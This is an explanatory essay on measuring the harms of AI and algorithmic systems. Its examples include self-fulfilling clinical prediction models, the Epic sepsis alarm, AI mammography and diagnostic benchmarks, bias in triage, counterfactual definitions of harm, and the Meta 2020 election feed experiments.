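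Net benefit still depends on what counts as a true positive. Suppose 30 of the 100 cancers would never have caused harm, and that model A finds all 30 while model B finds only ten. Both models then find 60 dangerous cancers. If the harmless ones count as false alarms, net benefit at a threshold of 5 percent is 0.043 for model A and 0.054 for model B, so the ranking reverses. This calculation still understates the harm from model A's extra detections, because a patient with a harmless cancer usually goes through treatment as well as a biopsy.

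### When an accurate prediction makes itself true

Net benefit and accuracy are both calculated from records of what happened to patients, but a model can change what happens to patients after its release. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model can harm patients while its accuracy holds steady or improves.

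In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. The treatment has serious side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have lower predicted survival, so their doctors stop giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping and now gives it only to patients who don't benefit.

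The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 patients in each group. Patients with slow tumours have the same survival rate throughout because their treatment stays the same.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Alive after six months, fast tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
| Share of survivors with slow tumours | 58% | 70% |
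| Share of deaths with fast tumours | 63% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For a model that sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of the two percentages above it. It rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more, even though 20 more people have died. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

The proof covers a simple case. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated everybody or nobody. The model then sorts patients by one yes-or-no feature, doctors treat one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors treat only the group with the better forecast, and treatment doesn't lower the chance of survival in either group, the AUC stays the same or goes up. The new policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting, or gives it to a group that does worse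 with it. Neither condition depends on how well the model performed on old data, so even an excellent validation study doesn't show that the policy is harmless.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found in simulations that this does not require unusual circumstances. Harmful policies with a rising AUC appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some runs, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

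A model's AUC can also fall because the model helped patients. If doctors give a cholesterol drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, those patients' heart attack rate moves closer to everyone else's. This lowers the AUC, and a hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance. Whether a change in AUC is good or bad therefore depends on what doctors did before and what they do now.

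| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | High-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody treated | High-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Low-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody treated | Low-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

More surprisingly, the paper shows that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after its release, meaning its probabilities match what happens to patients, then using it to guide treatment has not improved outcomes. For each group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. A calibration check would raise an alarm in the cancer example, where the model predicts 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30 percent survive. But it would also raise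 an alarm after a successful cholesterol programme, because fewer people would have had heart attacks than the model predicted.

Real treatment policies are rarely all or nothing, and real models use many features, so hospitals can't get the answer directly from the table. The danger is still realistic, because doctors use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also note that American and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring AI after release mostly concerns predictive performance. They recommend tracking treatment decisions and patient outcomes, and ideally running a *cluster randomised trial*, in which researchers give the model to some doctors but not others and compare the outcomes of the two sets of patients.

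### An early sepsis alarm

Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, supplied those hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a large test of it. Andrew Wong and his co-authors at the University of Michigan published one in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays from late 2018 to 2019, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis.

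The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the company's own documents. At a threshold within the company's recommended range, it raised alarms in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 cases. These alarms are better than none if a missed case is more than about seven times as bad as a needless alarm. If a missed case is more than 17 times as bad, staff should treat every patient as a possible case rather than rely on the model at that threshold.

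That calculation overstates the model's benefit, because it assumes that doctors would have missed every case without the model. Wong and his co-authors found 183 times when the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. For each of these alarms, the model raised 37 others.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give two possible explanations for a low AUC after release. The model may transfer badly to a new hospital, or staff may be acting on its warnings and preventing the outcome it predicts, so correct warnings look like false alarms. Preventive action by staff can't explain the 1,709 patients who developed sepsis without an alarm. Poor transfer is common. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 108 studies, describes sepsis models that lost accuracy when they moved between hospitals with different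 patients, routines and record-keeping.

The model's prediction target was also part of the problem. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and his co-authors found that the model did little better than guessing when they counted only the scores it produced before doctors suspected sepsis. Much of its apparent predictive ability came from signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. Epic released a revised version in 2022 with a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The Michigan figures are for the first version, so they are a poor guide to the current one's performance.

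### A randomised trial of breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI as van Amsterdam and colleagues favour, by comparing patients' outcomes, although it randomised women instead of doctors. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which an AI system sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers. The analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

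The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good proxy for the third target because most interval cancers have caused symptoms. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12 percent reduction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. What the trial did establish is that AI-supported screening was not much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside that limit. That is still a valuable result, because the AI also cut radiologists'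 reading work by 44 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but overdiagnosis can also raise sensitivity. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Finding a harmless cancer at screening adds one to both numbers, which increases the ratio.

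The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with about 262 and 93 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the other 65 or so may be dangerous cancers that radiologists would otherwise have caught at the next round, when they were larger, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Earlier results from the trial showed that 23 of the extra cancers were *in situ*, meaning that they had not spread from where they began, and many such cancers never do.

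Encouragingly, the AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large or advanced (38 against 48), or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and the differences are small enough to be partly chance. If AI led to earlier detection of dangerous cancers, radiologists should find fewer of them in the AI group in the next screening rounds. If they find similar numbers in both groups, more of the extra cancers were probably harmless. A much larger or longer trial would be needed to find out whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

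### What happens to doctors' own skill

A model can also change the people who use it. Colonoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer, and some now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and their co-authors (2025) studied how using this software affects doctors' work when it is off. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software at the end of 2021. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

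Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

This was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial, so other changes could explain the result. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, below their earlier rate without it. Reliance on AI is unlikely to explain that, so patients or working conditions had probably changed too. Finding adenomas is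 also a proxy for preventing cancer, and most adenomas never become cancer.

If the effect is real, it can make trial results misleading. In the second period, the detection rate was 25 percent with the software and 22 percent without it, an apparent gain of about three percentage points. But if using the software had lowered the doctors' unaided rate from 28 percent, that gain would only offset part of a loss the software had caused. A loss of skill across a profession is societal harm in the sense used earlier, because it would affect patients whom the software never examined and would not show up in the software's accuracy figures.

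### Simulated patients and the price of tests

General-purpose language models can now take on the whole process of diagnosis. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, which the company announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system can ask about a patient, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results come in. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

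*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation turns each published case into a kind of interview. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. A third model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. Physicians who checked 112 of the judge's verdicts disagreed with five.

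The team counted the price of tests so that a system could not score well by ordering every test. Each round of questions and examination counts as a doctor's visit and costs $300. A language model matches each test to a standard billing code, and the price comes from a large American health system's 2023 price list. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.

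| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, no references | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, economical | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the 2025 figures, the economical form of the panel was barely more accurate than o3 but cut the cost by more than two-thirds. Since the underlying model was the same, this is strong evidence that the priorities a system is given affect its clinical decisions. Without such instructions, language models seem to order tests and referrals freely. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as physicians' plans.

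In the table, moving from the economical version to the most accurate one costs $4,787 more per case and solves 5.6 more cases in every hundred, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth the money could depend on whether the disease is curable, which a score based on accuracy and cost doesn't measure. In the 2026 study, a version designed to limit costs reached 81 percent accuracy, two points below the best, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

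Nori and colleagues used monetary cost as a proxy for several burdens, including invasiveness and delay. The proxy is rough, since a cheap procedure can be painful or risky and an expensive scan can be harmless. Unnecessary tests also do harm by leading to more tests, as when a needless scan sometimes reveals a harmless shadow that ends in a biopsy. The simulation probably understates this harm because, when someone orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and found none that gave away the diagnosis, but they could not check whether the made-up results matched what the tests would have shown.

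The journal cases also came from unusual patients whose doctors eventually found a diagnosis worth publishing. None of these patients were healthy, so the cases don't measure how often a system would find disease in healthy people, and net benefit can't be calculated without that false positive rate. The comparison with doctors is also limited. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that the physicians in the 2025 version could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The 2026 study gave some physicians references, which raised their score by 14 points, but still left out the specialists who would normally handle such cases.

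A separate study, also in *Science*, supports the accuracy result. An OpenAI model working from real, unedited emergency department records reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). One of the study's researchers cautioned that a model can get the main diagnosis right and still suggest things the patient does not need, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

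Both studies measure the second target, confirmed disease, and neither measured how the AI's answers affected patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients, rather than simulated ones, will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study can show whether patients do better only if the researchers also let the assessments influence care and track the results.

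### Missed diagnoses in under-served groups

A model can be accurate on average and still keep missing illnesses in one group of patients. Zhao and colleagues trace this to sparse data on people with little access to care, training that minimises the average error, and the use of a single threshold for the whole population.

Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, may give readings that are too high for people with darker skin. A model that relies on those readings can miss a patient who is short of oxygen. If the same readings also determine which patients are recorded as deteriorating, the error won't show up in the model's test results either.

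Much of the evidence that models miss disease more often in some groups comes from chest X-rays. Earlier research found that standard image models more often failed to detect disease in patients who were Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tried to reduce these gaps with AEquity, their measure of how easily an algorithm learns about each group. They calculate it for each group separately and for the groups combined. If combining the groups makes learning no harder, the disadvantaged group is probably just under-sampled, and a balanced sample should help. If combining them makes learning harder, the disadvantaged group's cases are more varied, and developers should collect extra data from that group in particular.

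Choosing the training data this way reduced the gap in AUC between groups by 29 to 96.5 percent, depending on the condition. For Black patients on Medicaid, it reduced the gap in precision by 94.6 percent but the gap in missed diagnoses by only a third. A hospital that audited only precision would have thought the problem almost solved, even though most of the gap in missed diagnoses remained.

More data can't fix label bias. The labels in large X-ray collections usually come from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists miss more disease in some groups, the measured gap between groups is smaller than the real one.

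Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center avoided this problem by using patients' later outcomes (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). They took emergency records from two American hospital systems and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which patient should be seen first, then changed a single detail in the record and asked again. Across 221,556 tests, adding one stigmatising detail lowered the priority of some patients who later got worse. Nothing else in the record had changed, so the detail must have caused the shift. Because the tests used old records, they measure how the models rank patients, not how long patients wait in hospitals that use the models.

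## Why harm to society is hard to measure

Researchers can rerun a triage model with one detail changed, but they cannot observe the same country over the same period both with and without a recommender system. The same problem arises with a single patient, where it is easier to understand.

### The missing counterfactual

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two imaginary treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent of patients recover. But half of the patients the risky treatment kills, a tenth of all patients, would have lived without it.

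To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues compare each person's outcome with the outcome under a *default*, such as no treatment or the system already in use. If Y is a number that is higher for better outcomes, then

expected counterfactual harm = E[max(0, Y(default) − Y(system))]

The max sets the harm to zero for anyone who does at least as well with the system, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for the gentle treatment and 0.1 for the risky one. Swapping the two outcomes in the formula gives the expected benefit, which is 0.3 for the gentle treatment and 0.4 for the risky one. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, and a trial that compares recovery rates measures only this difference.

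In practice, nobody sees the same person's outcome under both the old system and the new one. If 60 percent of patients recover under each, the results are consistent with both columns of the table.

| | New system affects nobody | New system harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover under both systems | 60% | 20% |
| Would recover only under the old one (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Would recover only under the new one (helped) | 0% | 40% |
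| Would recover under neither | 40% | 0% |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the general range. If p₀ is the recovery rate under the old system and p₁ is the rate under the new one,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The upper limit here is 40 percent, the smaller of 60 and 40, because the new system can harm only people who would have recovered under the old one but don't under the new one.

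Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are young and recover 90 percent of the time under either system, while the other half are old and recover 30 percent of the time. Switching systems can harm at most 10 percent of the young and 30 percent of the old, or 20 percent overall. Such information can also raise the lower limit. Kallus used data from a French experiment to consider replacing private job counselling with public counselling. Slightly more people would find work within six months. But when the analysis included facts about the job seekers, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero, so some people must do worse, though the data could not identify them.

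Researchers can also measure harm by adding assumptions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies tools that give a decision maker a short list of options. It shows that data can determine the harm if people's answers would change with the list in a regular way, a condition called monotonicity. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that assumptions of this general kind cannot be tested, because they concern two outcomes that never occur together.

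### Objections to counterfactual harm

Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. Bob is worse off than if she had, so a simple counterfactual definition counts her decision as harm, although most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues reply that whether she harmed him depends on the default. Alice owes Bob nothing, so the default is that he gets no clubs. If she were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid, the default would be handing them over, and withholding them would be harm.

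Harm can be measured against a default, but choosing the default requires a moral judgment. For a social media feed, the default could be a chronological feed, last year's ranking or no social media at all, and the same feed might be harmful compared with one of these and beneficial compared with another. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) includes a default level of well-being in its definition of harm, but somebody still has to choose that level.

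In another case, Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The simple definition compares Bob's loss with what would have happened without Alice, so it counts no harm. Richens and colleagues reply by counting only the theft's direct effect on Bob and leaving out its effect on Eve. On this view, a platform could not excuse showing its users a false story by arguing that they would have seen it on a rival site. A regulator deciding whether to ban something would still need to know what the rival would do.

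Some statisticians would avoid counterfactual harm altogether. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) describes an alternative called *interventionist* harm. A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. A randomised trial can measure this directly.

They also warn that policies designed to limit counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. Suppose a drug saves 12 patients in every 100 and kills 10 who would have lived, so using it means two fewer deaths. A rule that counts each death caused by the drug twice would reject it, because 20 is more than 12. Defenders can reply that a doctor's duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save. But nobody learns which patients the drug killed and which would have died anyway, or can check directly whether the policy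 achieved its aim. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) also gives this as the main limitation of the counterfactual measures it develops.

In a *Rejoinder* (2024) to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend counterfactual reasoning about harm, Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the two definitions lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The decisions can differ when people give more weight to harm than to an equal benefit.

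They can also differ when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud give an invented example of tuberculosis treatment, with outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1: death (one-sixth of patients) | 4: dormant infection (five-sixths) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2: extensively drug-resistant infection (half) | 5: cure with side effects (half) |
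| Weak antibiotics | 3: less resistant infection (five-sixths) | 6: cure without side effects (one-sixth) |

At most half of patients do worse on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at most half do worse on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A hospital that switched whenever a new option harmed no more people than it helped could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

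This happens because the share harmed counts a small loss the same as a large one, and because the default changes with each comparison. Measuring every option against the same default would prevent the circle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a value and compare the averages, which also prevents it. But people can disagree about the values, and in the paper strong antibiotics rank first with one set of values and last with another.

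For most teams, average outcomes by group are the better starting point, because other people can check them. Kallus's range is a useful warning about how much harm an average might fail to show.

### Harms too rare to see in a trial

Even an average effect can be hard to detect if the harm is rare. Researchers usually want a study to have 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If the harm occurs at rate p₀ without the system and p₁ with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

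n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Cases per 10,000 without the system | Cases per 10,000 with it | People needed per group | Extra cases among 200 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 43,000 | 400,000 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 235,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.3 million | 4,000 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 16.5 million | 2,000 |

Detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 cases of a harm per 10,000 users would take a study with about 4.3 million people in each group, yet a rise that small would mean 4,000 extra cases on a platform with 200 million users. If a study of 10,000 users finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000, or 60,000 people among 200 million.

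Large platforms can run experiments of this size. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes a 2010 study, run with Facebook, that randomly assigned 61 million users messages encouraging them to vote. But the researchers needed to know who had voted, and they could match only 6 million of those users to public voting records. To measure a harm such as self-injury, researchers would need medical records, which are private.

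Combining studies helps researchers detect effects that are small but widespread. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. Pooled with earlier experiments, its results suggest that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. A single study would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably.

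### When one person's treatment affects another

A simple comparison between groups assumes that treating one person doesn't change anyone else's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this *interference*. Facebook's message encouraging people to vote added about 60,000 votes from people who saw it, and about 280,000 from people influenced by friends who had seen it. Counting only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four-fifths of its effect.

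Interference can also distort the comparison. Suppose turnout is 50 percent without any message. Seeing the message adds 1 percentage point, and having friends who see it adds 2. If everyone in the experiment has such friends, turnout is 53 percent among those who see the message and 52 percent among those who don't. The experiment measures an effect of 1 point, but sending the message to everyone would raise turnout by 3 points.

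Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or schools to one group or the other, so that most of a person's friends are in the same group. That leaves fewer units to compare, which makes the estimate less precise. This design also can't measure effects that reach everyone. If an algorithm ranks angry posts higher, politicians may start writing angrier ones, which people in the control group will see too.

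### The 2020 election experiments

Around the 2020 American presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram to measure how social media affects politics. The lead academics took no money from Meta, registered their analysis plans before they had the data, and had the final say over the analysis and text. Meta could not block publication.

| Experiment | What changed for participants | Detected effect on political attitudes |
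|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | For three months, they saw the newest posts first | None |
| Like-minded sources | For three months, Facebook showed them less from people and pages that shared their politics | None on eight main measures |
| Reshares | Facebook hid posts that others had reshared | None |
| Deactivation | They left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election | Close to zero on polarisation |

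In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no change in political attitudes, knowledge or offline behaviour. According to the magazine Reason, they concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects".

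*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 participants. Facebook estimated each person's political leaning and showed content lower in the feed if it came from friends, groups and pages with the same leaning. Like-minded content fell from 53.7 percent of what participants saw to 36.2 percent. Content from sources with the opposite leaning filled only part of the gap, rising from 20.7 to 27.9 percent. Content from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent.

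Nyhan and colleagues surveyed participants up to five times before and after the election. They found no measurable effect on any of their eight main attitude measures and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. After correcting for the number of tests, they also found no significant effect in any of 272 planned comparisons within subgroups. One possible reason is that political content made up only 6.9 percent of the median Facebook user's feed.

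The third experiment, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that reshares spread political news but did not detectably change beliefs or opinions. For the deactivation experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, drew on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and randomised a subset of them. Leaving either platform had almost no effect on polarisation or turnout. Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) highlights a possible exception. People who left Facebook may have been less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but this result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

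These are good estimates of what happens when some individuals change their feeds for a few weeks or months. They are less informative about changes at the extremes. Nyhan and colleagues had enough participants to detect an average shift in hostility towards political opponents as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. If the ranking made everyone more hostile by half that amount, and hostility follows a bell curve, about 10,000 more of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users would be at least three standard deviations above the old average. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the experiment could not have detected a shift that small.

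The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Politicians, newspapers and participants' friends were still writing for the ordinary ranking, so the results can't show what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone.

### Effects that build up slowly

Most participants had used Facebook before the experiments began. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture the effects of that earlier use, although they found no sign that results differed by how long people had been on the platform. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, Matthew Gentzkow says the deactivation experiment does not rule out other contributions to polarisation over time.

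In a later experiment, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues studied 4,965 active X users in 2023 and found effects of the algorithmic feed that lasted after people returned to a chronological one, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. If an algorithm changes people's views and the change persists, an experiment that switches the algorithm off will find little effect even though switching it on had one.

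Short experiments can find effects if they change the right content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested one kind of post instead of one kind of source. They altered the feeds of 1,256 American X users during the summer of 2024 without needing X's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. When they filtered out posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and hostility towards opponents, participants felt less negative about the other side. This finding is compatible with the 2020 results, because a feed with fewer like-minded sources can still contain plenty of hostility, but it makes it harder to conclude that ranking has no effect on polarisation.

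### The dispute over emergency changes

The chronological feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared a chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary ranking. But during those months, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking, some meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that the changes may have led readers to misinterpret the study.

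Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the ranking seemed to protect users from such content. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. They think the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the original result.

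A rough calculation shows how large that part might be. The ranked feed had about 59 views of untrustworthy content for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's number by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22 percent instead of 41. The true correction could be smaller, since 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted every post by users with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for factual accuracy.

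*Science*, which had published the original study, published the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original authors, according to Courthouse News. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports the editorial's view that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

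The criticism seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It does less damage to the results on attitudes, especially in the like-minded sources experiment, where both groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected both. But all the 2020 results come from an unusual period, on platforms that were changing during the research.

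### Outcomes recorded only for people the system selected

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of those 600 repay. The lender knows that 60 approvals were mistakes, but not how many of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. If it keeps retraining the model on its own loans, it may never discover that it is wrongly refusing applicants from a whole neighbourhood.

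A treatment's effect is also hard to estimate when we don't know how the people who take it differ from those who don't. Suppose half of patients choose a treatment and 70 percent of them recover, while 50 percent of the others recover. If everyone had taken the treatment, the overall recovery rate could have been anywhere from 35 to 85 percent. If nobody had, it could have been from 25 to 75 percent. The treatment's effect could therefore be anything from −40 to +60 percentage points. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that without further assumptions, such a range always includes zero.

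The lender could approve a random 100 of the 400 people it would have refused. If 70 of them repaid, it could estimate that roughly 250 to 310 of the 400 would have repaid, though it would lose money on the other 30 loans. A court could hardly release defendants at random, so some mistaken detentions will go undetected.

### Constructs that people dispute

Researchers also have to decide what counts as harm. Polarisation can mean disliking people on the other side, holding more extreme positions, or taking the party line on every issue. Nyhan and colleagues measured each of these separately, along with outcomes such as respect for election norms, because one can change without the others. Some people would not consider every kind of polarisation harmful, since a society may divide more sharply because one side has started objecting to an injustice.

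Even with a precise measure, the number of people in an "echo chamber" depends on where the cutoff is set. In Nyhan and colleagues' data, 51.2 percent of American Facebook users qualify if the cutoff is seeing more than half of their content from like-minded sources, and 20.6 percent qualify if it is three-quarters. Both figures also depend on classifying sources by the politics of their users or audience, which means that even holiday photographs count as conservative content if a conservative friend posts them.

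Broader concepts, such as freedom, are even harder to measure. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the research group Freedom House rates freedom in each country on 25 factors, including courts, elections and free expression. An AI system might improve some of these and damage others, and the overall result would depend on how much weight each factor gets.

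### Several causes at once

Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI could harm the information people rely on. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine were one-off studies in artificial settings, whereas in real life AI-generated content is one influence among many. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* describes similarly mixed evidence about social media, where false content circulates widely in some communities but is a tiny part of what most people see.

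Lai and colleagues discuss how AI-generated falsehoods might affect evacuations during disasters. Officials can count the people who stay behind, but people also stay because they never received the order, can't afford to leave, or have pets or disabled relatives. To isolate the effect of a false report, researchers would have to account for all of these.

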